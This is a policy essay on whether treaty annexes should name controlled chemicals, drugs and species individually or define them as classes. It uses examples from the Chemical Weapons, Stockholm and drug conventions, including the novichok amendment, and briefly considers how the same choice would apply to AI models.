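# Controlled items in treaty lists: naming each item or defining a class

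## What a treaty list does and how an entry can be written

A controlled-items list is the part of a treaty that identifies the things its rules apply to, such as chemicals, drugs, animals or equipment. The rules are usually in the main text and the list in an annex. Each line of the list is an entry. An entry can name one thing, such as a single pesticide, or define a class, including members that nobody has made or discovered yet. Drafters of chemical, drug and wildlife treaties have long had to choose between the two, and drafters of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would too.

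An annex normally binds states as fully as the rest of the treaty does. Drafting guidance from ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization, describes an annex as an integral part of the text and gives "appendix" and "schedule" as other names for it. Annexes usually contain technical details and long lists that would make the main articles hard to read. Some treaties limit annexes to this kind of material. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, for example, restricts its annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material.

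An annex affects what a treaty obliges states to do, even though it looks technical. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023), a survey of 691 environmental agreements, includes the rules for changing annexes because lists of species, substances and limits "clearly impact the scope of states' obligations". For example, the main text may oblige states to stop making the listed chemicals, but a factory owner has to check the annex to find out whether the plant must close.

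### What follows from a listing

The harshest consequence of listing is a ban. Annex A of the Stockholm Convention lists the persistent organic pollutants that states must eliminate. These are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) added the insecticide chlorpyrifos. States must end its production and use unless they notify the convention's secretariat that they intend to continue under an exemption. The exemptions cover specific uses, including the control of ticks on cattle and termites in building foundations, and a table lists the crops that farmers may still spray and the pests they may target on each.

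Other treaties permit the listed items but require monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, and *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the OPCW, which administers the convention, explains how the duties vary with the risk. A state may produce no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year and hold no more than one tonne at any time. Schedule 3, which carries lighter duties, includes triethanolamine, an ingredient of shampoo. Much of the burden of declarations and inspections falls on industry. According to DESNZ, the British government department responsible for the convention, the United Kingdom must file detailed declarations every year on plant sites that work with certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit a number of sites around the world. The schedules determine which chemicals the inspection rules cover, not what counts as a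 chemical weapon, so a poison that appears in none of them can still be illegal as a weapon.

Listing can also restrict trade. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, has three appendices. Traders need both an import and an export permit for a species in the first, and governments grant these only in exceptional circumstances, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES Appendices*. The drug treaties regulate businesses more closely. UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) explains that under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, manufacturers and distributors generally need a government licence, and each international shipment of a drug on the stricter schedules needs its own authorisations. Governments must also estimate in advance how much of each drug their hospitals and factories will need.

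How much harm a badly written entry does depends on which of these duties it triggers. An overly broad entry is a nuisance if it only requires an annual form, but if it triggers a ban, it could take a useful medicine or solvent off the market.

### Who can change the list

States often make the annex easier to change than the main text. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, amending the convention itself requires a special conference at which a majority of all members vote in favour and no member votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. A change to the annex on chemicals requires neither a special conference nor ratification. The organisation's director-general evaluates the proposal and its executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no state objects within 90 days, the change passes, and it normally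 binds every member 180 days after the official notice. If any state objects, the question goes to the next meeting of the full membership.

The Stockholm Convention lets states opt out of new listings. Its members adopt a new listing at their regular conference, and each state then has one year to notify the United Nations that it cannot accept it. For chlorpyrifos, that year ends on 16 December 2026. Some states have instead declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it. The list therefore differs from country to country. Bélanger and Morin found that, of 20 substances added since the convention began, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China eleven.

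A smaller body, the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs, decides whether to list a drug after the World Health Organization has reviewed it. The commission has 53 member states. Under the 1961 convention it can only accept or reject the World Health Organization's recommendation, by a simple majority of those voting. It has more freedom under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, but at least 36 members must vote in favour. Members of the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, can add a chemical to its main list only by consensus, so one government can delay an entry for years.

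Bélanger and Morin describe choices like these as a trade-off between control, meaning each state's power over changes, and adaptability, meaning how easily a state can secure a change it wants. They found 163 procedures that apply to annexes alone, so the trade-off is common. The wording of the entries also affects it. A list of single names needs a new decision for every new substance, so a slow procedure leaves it out of date. A broad entry needs fewer decisions because it already covers some future substances. States that refuse to give up their veto over the list therefore have more reason to write broad entries, but also more reason to fear them, since each one commits them to controlling substances they have not seen.

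### Names and rules

An item listing is an entry that names one specific thing. A class listing defines a group by a rule, so that every member comes under control without anyone having to name it. (In drug law the usual term for a class listing is "generic definition".)

Suppose the residents of a block of flats want to stop loud music at night. Their first rule bans one loudspeaker by make and model number. That is an item listing. Everyone can tell whether a given speaker is on the list, and anyone can get round the rule by buying a different one. So the residents consider three kinds of class rule:

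- A structural definition goes by what an item consists of or how its makers build it: no speaker with a cone wider than 20 centimetres.
- A functional definition goes by what an item can do in a test: no speaker that can reach 90 decibels at a distance of one metre.
- An effect-based definition goes by the result an item produces in people or in the world: no speaker that wakes a neighbour.

The structural rule requires only a tape measure, but it covers a large speaker that its owner plays softly and misses a small one with a powerful amplifier. The functional rule is closer to the real complaint and requires a sound meter and an agreed way of measuring. The effect-based rule is the closest to the complaint but the hardest to apply in advance, because the answer depends on the walls and on how lightly the neighbour sleeps.

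Treaties mix these forms. CITES covers roughly 5,000 species of animals and 28,000 of plants, and UC Davis Library's *CITES-Listed Species* notes that the appendices include whole groups, such as parrots, cacti and orchids, while some entries cover only one subspecies or one geographically separate population. The Stockholm amendments of 2025 also use both forms. One entry names chlorpyrifos and gives the registry number that chemists use to identify it. Another defines long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, a family of fluorine compounds, by the structural formula CₙF₂ₙ₊₁COOH, where n can be any whole number from 8 to 20. The formula covers thirteen chain lengths, and the rest of the entry adds their salts and the substances that may turn into them.

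The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses both family formulas and single compounds, as OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains. The Convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, by their effects. They are chemicals outside the schedules that can quickly cause irritation or disabling physical effects in people, and these effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

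The criteria for adding an item to a list are different from a class listing, though the two are easy to confuse. The same convention has guidelines for each schedule. For the first, states should consider whether a chemical has a history as a weapon, how toxic it is, and whether it has any real peaceful use. States only weigh these criteria when deciding on an addition, so a new compound might meet every one and still be off the schedule. Under a class listing, a compound that fits the formula has been controlled since the entry took effect, with no separate decision needed.

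Even when an entry names a specific chemical, someone must decide which versions of it the name covers. Chemists can make a version of a molecule with heavier isotopes of the same elements, and it may have a different registry number or none. The OPCW text reports its scientific advisers' view that such versions belong in the same schedule as the original, and that registry numbers alone should not determine whether a version is covered.

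### Counting the errors

An entry can go wrong by missing harmful items (under-coverage) or by controlling harmless or useful ones (over-coverage).

Suppose a family of 1,000 related chemicals contains 200 that are harmful and 800 that are not. If states list twenty of the harmful chemicals by name, they control no harmless ones but miss 180 harmful ones. If they replace those names with a single class entry, "any member of this family", they cover all 200 harmful chemicals but also control the 800 harmless ones. A third option is a narrower rule based on a feature that most of the harmful members share. Such a rule might cover 300 chemicals, 190 of them harmful.

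| Entry | Harmful members reached | Under-coverage | Over-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty named chemicals | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| One class entry, whole family | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| One class entry, tighter rule | 190 | 10 | 110 |

The twenty names produce 180 errors, all missed harmful chemicals, and the whole-family entry produces 800, all harmless chemicals controlled needlessly. These two kinds of error rarely matter equally. If one miss is *w* times as bad as one needless control, the weighted total is 180*w* for the names and 800 for the whole-family entry, so the broad entry is better once *w* exceeds 800/180, or about 4.4. Most people would put *w* far above that for a family of nerve agents, but they might not for a family with dozens of medicines in it. The tighter rule has a weighted total of 10*w* + 110, which is less than 180*w* whenever *w* is above roughly 0.65, so it is better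 than the names even if a miss is somewhat less serious than a needless control.

Much therefore depends on finding a feature that distinguishes harmful chemicals from harmless ones. The example assumes that drafters know which 200 members are harmful, but they seldom would. They may have tested thirty and be guessing about the rest. They can narrow the class afterwards by naming exceptions, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for a few compounds that would otherwise fall within its formulas, but somebody has to notice each harmless chemical and argue for exempting it.

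The count also treats every member as equally likely to turn up. If manufacturers know how to make only the twenty named chemicals, leaving out the other 180 does no harm for now. But the listing may give makers and buyers a reason to look for an uncontrolled substitute, which is known as displacement. The count can also overstate the harm of over-coverage, since controlling a harmless chemical that nobody wants does little damage. The totals also change if the family grows. If chemists discover 50 more members next year and 10 of them are harmful, the twenty names miss 190 harmful chemicals instead of 180, while the whole-family entry covers all ten new ones without a vote, along with another 40 harmless ones.

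### The same choice for AI

For the neural networks behind today's AI systems, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, together with the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Most of the parameters are called weights. The parameters are stored in files that people can copy, and anyone who has them, the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model. An AI system is the model plus other parts, including a user interface such as a chat program. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

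A treaty that restricted dangerous models would need a list, and its drafters could name particular models or define categories. As with the loudspeakers, a category can be defined by structure, function or effect. A limit on training compute is a structural definition because it concerns how the developer built the model. A rule about what the model can do in a test is functional, and a rule about the harm its use causes is effect-based.

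Names may be less stable for models than for chemicals. The registry number for chlorpyrifos will still identify the same molecule in fifty years, but a developer can retrain a model and keep its name, or rename a model without changing its weights. Sun and colleagues add that regulators cannot always tell whether a modification has changed the model or only the system around it. Defining a category avoids the problem of names, but the drafters have to choose a feature that will still correlate with danger in future models.

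## Listing items one at a time: what it secures and how it is outrun

Under the United Nations drug conventions, states normally add substances to the lists one at a time. Each addition goes through detection, evidence gathering, expert review, a vote and entry into force. Controls on three substances entered into force in 2026. The quickest took about three years from the first report to the start of control, and the slowest took about eleven.

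### From first report to legal control

Forensic chemists detect most new drugs when they find an unfamiliar compound in a police seizure or a blood sample. Governments and laboratories report such finds to the Early Warning Advisory, a database run by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). These reports have no legal effect. The formal listing procedure begins when a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General. UNODC says the notification should give the substance's chemical formula and known name, with supporting material such as statistics or clinical data.

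The evidence must then meet the test in Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's text of the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971). WHO must find either that the substance can cause dependence and can act on the central nervous system strongly enough to disturb, for example, perception, movement or mood, or that it leads to abuse and ill effects similar to those of a drug already on the lists. In both cases, there must also be sufficient evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that makes it a public health and social problem. The word "likely" allows some prediction, but in practice much of the evidence is of harm that has already happened. For the three substances of 2026, WHO (2026) cites overdose deaths, poisonings, and detections in fake medicines and vaping liquids.

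WHO's committee of independent experts met from 20 to 22 October 2025 to review all three, according to UNODC, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to list them the following March. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General sent out notice of the decisions on 29 May. Listings under the 1961 convention bind a state as soon as it receives the notice, while those under the 1971 convention take effect 180 days after the notice goes out.

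| Substance | First reported | Expert review | Vote | Control begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene (opioid) | 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| N-desethyl etonitazene (opioid) | 2021 | October 2025 | March 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| MDMB-FUBINACA (synthetic cannabinoid) | 2015 | October 2025 | March 2026 | 25 November 2026 |

The formal stages from the expert meeting onwards took seven months for the opioids and thirteen for the cannabinoid, so most of the delay came before the experts met. The procedure requires evidence of a public health problem, so listing tends to wait until there is one. For the cannabinoid, there may have been little to review for years. UNODC recorded five detections of it in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and most of the 113 toxicology cases date from 2024 and 2025.

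The conventions include a shortcut called provisional control. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can tell states to control a substance while it is still under review. The 1971 convention only obliges each state to consider doing so. According to the informal notes in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), one panellist at a UN session on scheduling that year recommended exploring this option for new synthetic drugs but said the treaties give few details of how it would work.

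### The case for naming

The best argument for the procedure is that much of the time it takes goes into establishing that the substance belongs on the list. Each entry is based on a file about that substance, and the Commission has to accept WHO's medical and scientific findings even when it decides against listing. A close chemical resemblance to a dangerous drug is not enough to meet the test in Article 2. If the experts make a mistake, it affects one substance, and the Commission can move or delete that entry without reopening any other.

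The experts can also review a single item again decades later. WHO recently reviewed coca leaf, the raw material of cocaine, for the first time in more than 30 years. It found that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea does not appear to pose significant public health risks. It still recommended keeping the leaf under the strict controls of Schedule I, because converting it into cocaine is easy and profitable. Growers who dislike that result can see that they would have to overturn the finding about conversion.

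Names also give clear notice, since a trader can look up a compound without having to judge what it resembles. American law has long had a second route alongside its lists. An unlisted substance can count as controlled if its effect or composition is similar to that of a strictly controlled drug and someone intends it for human consumption. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has said this route may give less effective control than listing the substance specifically.

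Naming each item also makes checking simpler. A laboratory can compare a sample with a reference measurement for the named compound, and a customs officer can compare the name on a permit with the name in the schedule. This advantage shrinks as the lists lengthen. UNODC told the 2024 session that the number of substances in the schedules of the 1961 and 1971 conventions had grown by 35% in a decade, and that countries would struggle to apply the controls without the right tools and guidelines.

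Listing items separately also lets the controls suit each one. In March 2025 the Commission put carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant that people misuse together with opioids, in Schedule IV of the 1971 convention, the lightest of the four, as UNODC reports. At the same session it put hexahydrocannabinol, a cannabis-like compound found in consumer products, in the stricter Schedule II. The convention also lets a state exempt a medicine containing a listed drug from some controls if the medicine carries a negligible risk of abuse and nobody can easily recover the drug from it. States may also let travellers carry small amounts for personal use, and let authorised people use a listed drug to capture animals. None of these concessions extends to Schedule I. A class entry that covered both a hospital medicine and a street drug would need written exceptions to suit each drug as well.

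Finally, states know exactly what they are agreeing to. The Commission votes on each substance separately, by show of hands. A state that cannot apply all the rules to a new entry under the 1971 convention has 180 days to send a notice with its reasons. It must still apply minimum controls, including licences for manufacturers and traders. Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, and the Council can confirm, change or reverse it.

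Listing may also reduce the use of the named drug, though the evidence is hard to interpret. The Commission first listed new stimulants of this kind in 2015. UNODC found that fewer countries reported most of them afterwards, although reports of one, mephedrone, rose from 2018. UNODC suggests several possible reasons for the general fall: the publicity of the WHO review, better information about risks, earlier national bans, and new drugs that makers designed to replace those about to be controlled. If replacement was the main reason, listing removed the named drugs from the market but left the overall problem much the same.

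### How new drugs outran the lists

UNODC uses the term "new psychoactive substances" for drugs of abuse that the international conventions do not control but that may threaten public health. The substances need not be newly invented. Governments had reported 166 of them by the end of 2009 and 251 by mid-2012, according to UNODC's *New psychoactive substances (NPS)*. The 2012 total exceeded the number of substances under international control, 234, for the first time.

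The gap then widened. UNODC's *Progress and challenges* (2016) put the total at more than 640 by April 2016, with about one new substance reaching the market every week. The total was 1,047 by December 2020 (UNODC, 2021) and 1,525 by August 2026 (UNODC, 2026). The Commission lists very few of these substances. In March 2025, shortly after UNODC recorded its 1,300th substance, the Commission listed five new substances and one medicine (UNODC, *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session*, 2025). A year later the count had risen by 144 to 1,444, and the Commission listed three more (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026).

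Running totals exaggerate the problem because they include drugs that have disappeared. The number on sale in a given year is a better guide. Countries reported 131 different substances in 2009 and 542 in 2019, according to another UNODC bulletin (2021). In its World Drug Report for 2021, UNODC saw a "positive trend of NPS containment", but the trend did not last. UNODC's *Identified NPS* counts 582 substances on the world market in 2023 and a record 755 in 2024, 118 of them new. Preliminary data do not suggest a further rise in 2025.

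European figures show a similar pause and recovery. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth in New/Novel Psychoactive Substances*, quoting the European Union's drugs agency, gives about 50 new substances a year from 2016 to 2022 and 26 in 2023. The agency, now called EUDA, counted 50 in 2025, bringing the number it monitors to 1,050 (EUDA, 2026).

New opioids arrived especially fast in the years before governments turned to class rules. Fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, has been under international control since 1964, and several related medicines were added to the lists in the 1980s. The number of new synthetic opioids on the world's markets rose from one in 2009 to 14 in 2015 and 56 in 2019, according to a UN report that Drug Policy Facts quotes. The count includes fentanyl analogues (close chemical relatives of fentanyl) and other opioids. American authorities generally listed such drugs by name until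 February 2018, when the DEA temporarily controlled a class of fentanyl relatives defined by their chemical structure.

Synthetic cannabinoids, manufactured drugs that imitate the effects of cannabis, have also kept changing. They were the largest group of newly identified substances in 2024. By the summer of 2026, the Commission had voted to list MDMB-FUBINACA, but control had not yet begun, and five countries in Europe and Africa were already reporting a newer synthetic cannabinoid, MADMB-4en-PINACA.

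EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) calls this pattern a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers evade controls by selling newer drugs or switching to different ingredients. Displacement can move up the supply chain, from drugs to their ingredients. European police seized 63.1 tonnes of ingredients for MDMA (ecstasy) in 2023 and 23.9 tonnes in 2024, while the number of MDMA laboratories that EU countries dismantled rose from 47 to 81. More than a third of the illicit laboratories made the main controlled ingredient as well as the drug, which EUDA attributes to efforts to get round the international controls.

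Substitutes can also be worse than the drugs they replace. At the 2024 session, a speaker from the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors how states apply the treaties, said that listing may inadvertently encourage criminal groups to create more potent drugs. Substitution also makes testing harder. According to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026), nitazene test strips often miss some drugs in this opioid family, which includes two of the substances listed in 2026.

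### The lag as arithmetic

Suppose makers bring out one new variant of a drug every three months, and each takes 24 months to reach the list. The first variant goes on sale in month 0, the second in month 3, and so on. By month 21 there are eight on sale and none on the list. In month 24 the first comes under control, but the ninth arrives. From then on, one variant leaves the uncontrolled group each time another joins it, so the number stays at eight:

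uncontrolled variants = arrival rate × listing delay = (1 every 3 months) × 24 months = 8

A delay of 12 months would leave four, and a delay of three months would leave one. The number reaches zero only if there is no delay or no new items appear.

This assumes that every variant stays on sale until it is listed, and many do not. UNODC puts the average life of a new substance in a national market at less than two years. If every variant sold for 20 months and then vanished, between six and seven would be on sale at any time. Cutting the delay from 36 months to 24 would make no difference, because every variant would still be gone before it was listed. All three drugs in the table took more than two years to list, so they were unusually persistent, or came back, or survived by moving between countries.

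Most variants are never listed, which changes the calculation again. Suppose four variants appear each year. The experts select one that would otherwise stay on sale and list it after 24 months, while the other three sell for 20 months and disappear. The uncontrolled total is then seven, made up of two selected variants (one a year for two years) and five others (three a year for 20 months). If listing took six months instead of 24, the total would fall only to 5.5. The harm might fall by more than that, since the experts try to pick the worst drugs.

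### What faster listing can and cannot fix

Some of the delay is procedural. Without the 180-day wait, control of MDMB-FUBINACA would have begun in May 2026 instead of November. National governments can also move much faster than the UN. An Indonesian official told the 2024 session that the country's health ministry can add a substance to its rules as needed, often within a month. Speed matters there because Indonesia also lists substance by substance, and its police cannot take legal action over a compound until it is listed. The United States has emergency procedures too, but they produce temporary controls because its courts require due process. Faster national action also makes countries' lists diverge, which makes it harder for their police forces and customs services to cooperate.

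Gathering the evidence is harder to speed up. Scientists need time to learn what a new drug does and how many people it harms, so a committee that decided sooner would often have less information. That would weaken the best argument for naming each item. Faster reporting from hospitals and laboratories would help without lowering the standard of evidence, and WHO asked the session for more real-time data.

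Listing is limited by the number of reviews as well as their speed. The expert committee's agenda for October 2026 included five new substances and two medicines, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026). Countries had reported 110 substances for the first time in the 2025/6 period. Even if each review took a single day, the other 105 would still be unlisted. Many of them may never matter, but someone has to assess them to find the ones that do.

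Faster listing could also prompt producers to introduce new variants faster. If the delay fell from 24 months to 12 but new variants began to arrive every six weeks instead of every three months, there would again be about eight uncontrolled variants on sale. The market can continue as long as one acceptable substitute is on sale, so even a reduction from eight variants to one may achieve much less than it appears to.

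## Structural families in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Makers of new drugs can stay ahead of a list of names because a small change to a molecule takes it off the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by listing many nerve agents as families. A family entry defines a molecular structure in which some parts are fixed and others may vary, and it covers every chemical that fits. *The Chemical Universe* (Tang, Timperley and Forman, 2018), a briefing for diplomats, gives protection against "designer" compounds as one reason for using families. At that time the Convention's three schedules contained 29 single chemicals, three groups with 15 named compounds between them, and 11 families.

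### How to read a family entry

Entry A.1 of Schedule 1 covers the nerve agent sarin and its relatives. The OPCW's illustrated guide *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) gives the official wording as "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates".

The last word names the core, an arrangement of atoms around phosphorus that every member shares. The word "alkyl" appears once for each position that can vary. An alkyl group is a piece of a molecule made only of carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds between the carbons. The brackets after each "alkyl" give the groups that may go there:

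- The wide position can hold any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, in a straight chain, a branched chain or a ring.
- The narrow position can hold only four groups: methyl (one carbon), ethyl (two carbons) and the two forms of propyl (three carbons).

The entry defines a fixed core with two variable positions and lists the groups permitted at each. A chemist with an unfamiliar compound checks the core and then the two positions. If any check fails, the compound is outside A.1. Another entry may still cover it, and using it as a weapon would be illegal under the general purpose criterion, the convention's ban on toxic chemicals held for hostile ends. None of the checks concerns toxicity, so nobody needs test data to apply the entry, and a member of the family that turned out to be harmless would stay on the schedule.

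Two names, sarin and soman, appear below the formula, each with its registry number. Both substances have methyl at the narrow position. At the wide position, sarin has one of the propyl groups and soman has a six-carbon group. The names help readers who cannot follow the notation, and the registry numbers let them look up each substance, though a registry number cannot identify a whole family. The names do not affect what the entry covers, so sarin and soman would still be on the schedule if states deleted them from the text. The treaty uses "e.g." to show that the names are only examples. American regulations are more explicit. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 745*, a copy of the rules, has the words "Not limited to the following examples" above the two names.

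Those examples are easy to confuse with the names under some other headings. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) has an entry headed "Sulfur mustards", followed by nine chemicals and no "e.g.". The entry lists nine individual items under a shared title rather than defining a family, so it does not cover a related compound that is not among the nine.

Another difficulty is the word "dialkyl", which means two alkyl groups. Entry A.2, the family of the nerve agent tabun, has two narrow positions on the same nitrogen atom, each with the same four options. The two groups can differ, because a note at the head of the schedules includes all combinations unless the schedule expressly exempts them. The entry therefore covers ten pairs, four identical and six mixed, although a reader might think that only the identical pairs count.

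Countries must write these rules into their own law. *Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers, Isomer Enumeration, Ring Strain and Stereochemistry*, a 2020 paper by OPCW staff and other chemists, points out that national laws must account for the chemistry in the treaty text. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does this by reproducing both the A.1 formula and the note about combinations in its schedule of *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors*. If a legislature copied only the names, its law would cover just two of the thousands of chemicals in A.1.

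### Counting what one line covers

The size of the A.1 family depends mainly on how many alkyl groups fit the wide position. There is one possible group with one carbon and one with two, but there are two with three carbons, because the chain can join the core at its end or its middle. The number then rises quickly because longer chains can branch in more ways. *Number of rooted ternary trees with n nodes*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, gives the standard sequence for these counts. Each group can combine with any of the four at the narrow position.

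| Carbons at the wide position | Open-chain groups | Chemicals under A.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 (includes sarin) | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 (includes soman) | 17 | 68 |
| 7 | 39 | 156 |
| 8 | 89 | 356 |
| 9 | 211 | 844 |
| 10 | 507 | 2,028 |
| Total | 879 | 3,516 |

One line of the treaty covers 3,516 chemicals, even excluding ring structures and mirror-image forms. More than half of them have ten carbons at the position where the treaty allows up to ten, so the total depends heavily on that limit. A limit of nine would reduce the total to 1,488 and still cover sarin and soman.

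The same method works for the next two families. A.2 allows 879 groups at its wide position and ten pairs at the narrow ones, which gives 8,790 chemicals. A.3, the family of the nerve agent VX, also allows a hydrogen atom at the wide position, for 880 options. With ten pairs and a further choice of four groups, it covers 35,200 chemicals, not counting salts. The three families together cover 47,506 chemicals.

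With rings allowed, Tang and colleagues count 83 possible six-carbon groups, compared with 17 in the table, and put the three families together at more than 1.3 million chemicals. Totals with rings need some caution because they are easy to miscount. Rücker, Meringer and Wassermann (2021), in *Comment on "Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers, Isomer Enumeration, Ring Strain"*, showed that some of the counts in the 2020 paper were wrong.

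Some groups have the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space, such as mirror-image forms. Counting each arrangement separately raises the number of open-chain groups from 879 to 2,425, according to the OEIS sequence *Number of n-node steric rooted ternary trees*. That would make at least 9,700 chemicals under A.1. But the OPCW's scientific advisers recommend treating these forms as part of the parent chemical's entry, so counting them separately does not change what is controlled.

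Nobody knows how many of these chemicals have ever been made, and the best available guide is what states have declared. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, gives a total of 2,236 scheduled chemicals declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. That total covers all three schedules, yet it is smaller than the open-chain count for A.1 alone. It leaves out chemicals from secret programmes, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine need not declare them. The OPCW has a larger database of 35,942 scheduled chemicals, most of which no state has declared, but it still covers only a small fraction of the possible members.

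Almost all the members of A.1 are therefore chemicals that nobody has had a reason to make. Under the first section's method of counting errors, many of them might count as over-coverage, since no one has tested whether they are dangerous. In practice this does little harm, because Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use.

The drafters relied more on names for chemicals with more peaceful uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities, and all 17 of its entries name a single chemical. Schedule 2 falls between Schedules 1 and 3. Its entry B.4 is the largest family in the convention, with no upper limit on the number of members and only one exemption, according to Tang and colleagues. The members include ingredients of flame retardants. An entry this broad would be impractical under the tight production limits of Schedule 1, but Schedule 2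 permits commercial production and relies on declarations and inspections.

### The amendment after Salisbury

The schedules stayed the same for more than twenty years. Then, in March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That summer, the same agent, in a discarded perfume bottle, killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The agent was one of the novichoks, several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War.

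None of the families in Schedule 1 covered the novichoks. Entry A.1 covers thousands of variations on sarin, but these differ only in their alkyl groups, and the novichoks have different cores. Western governments knew about the novichoks by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments did not try to include them in the original schedules because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Listing families instead of names does not remove this problem, because a family entry has to publish the structure it controls and so reveals a whole group of weapons at once.

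Calls for an amendment began within weeks of the attack. In April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the procedure for changing the annex might apply, and Russia suggested that the OPCW's director-general draft some changes. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the governments making these calls had not fully understood that a member state must submit a formal proposal. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States did so that October, and Russia submitted a competing proposal on 30 November.

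The joint proposal covered two broad families of novichoks, one of which reportedly includes the Salisbury agent. Russia's proposal had five parts. Two covered limited subsets of the same families, and a third named a single novichok that the joint proposal had left out. The fourth covered carbamates, a different class of chemical that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as alternative structures for novichoks.

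| Chemicals | Joint proposal | Russian proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One novichok family | Broad family | Limited subset | Entry 13, broad version |
| The family that reportedly includes the Salisbury agent | Broad family | Limited subset | Entry 14, broad version |
| A further novichok | Absent | Single chemical | Entry 15, single chemical |
| Carbamates | Absent | Two families | Entry 16, two families |
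| Alternative novichok structures | Absent | Group of chemicals | Russia withdrew it |

In January 2019, the executive council backed the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The following month, the council voted down the Russian proposal. The main obstacle was the group of alternative structures, because the OPCW's technical staff judged that it did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted the proposal's five parts as a package, so this objection also held up the other four.

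States still had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the council's rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the full membership. Russia suggested merging the texts, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed group from its proposal, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The changes entered into force on 7 June 2020.

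Without the objections, the joint proposal could have entered into force in about October 2019, some eight months earlier than it did. The delay gave states two additional entries and a decision that no government had opposed. But it may also have helped anyone with something to hide, because according to Costanzi and Koblentz, states do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the novichoks were first developed.

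OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013 (revised 2022)* (2022) describes the new entries as three families and a single chemical, counting the carbamates as one family. The novichok families are much broader than A.1. Entry 13 allows groups of up to ten carbons at several positions. Counting only open chains, one of these positions has 880 options, including hydrogen, and two others have 386,760 possible pairs between them. Together these give about 340 million chemicals, without counting the variation at a further position. By the end of 2023, the NACWC total of declared chemicals included 84 from the new entries.

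States could adopt families on this scale because the Schedule 1 guidelines do not require evidence about each member. One ground for listing is that a chemical closely resembles others on the schedule and "can be expected to have" comparable properties. The United Nations drug conventions, by contrast, require findings about each substance. The novichoks were also easier to list because the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them. Before the final vote, the American government asked companies whether the proposed entries would affect their business.

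### Are the new entries too narrow?

An entry can cover hundreds of millions of chemicals by letting some parts of the molecule vary, but a weapon maker may still be able to avoid it easily by changing a part that the entry holds fixed. Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the amendment but argued that it left gaps of this kind. Their clearest example was entry 15, which names one novichok. They recommended replacing it with an entry for the chemical's whole family, like entries 13 and 14, so that weapon makers could not switch to close relatives. They also wanted states to add another novichok family and to survey the known carbamates for others that the schedules should cover.

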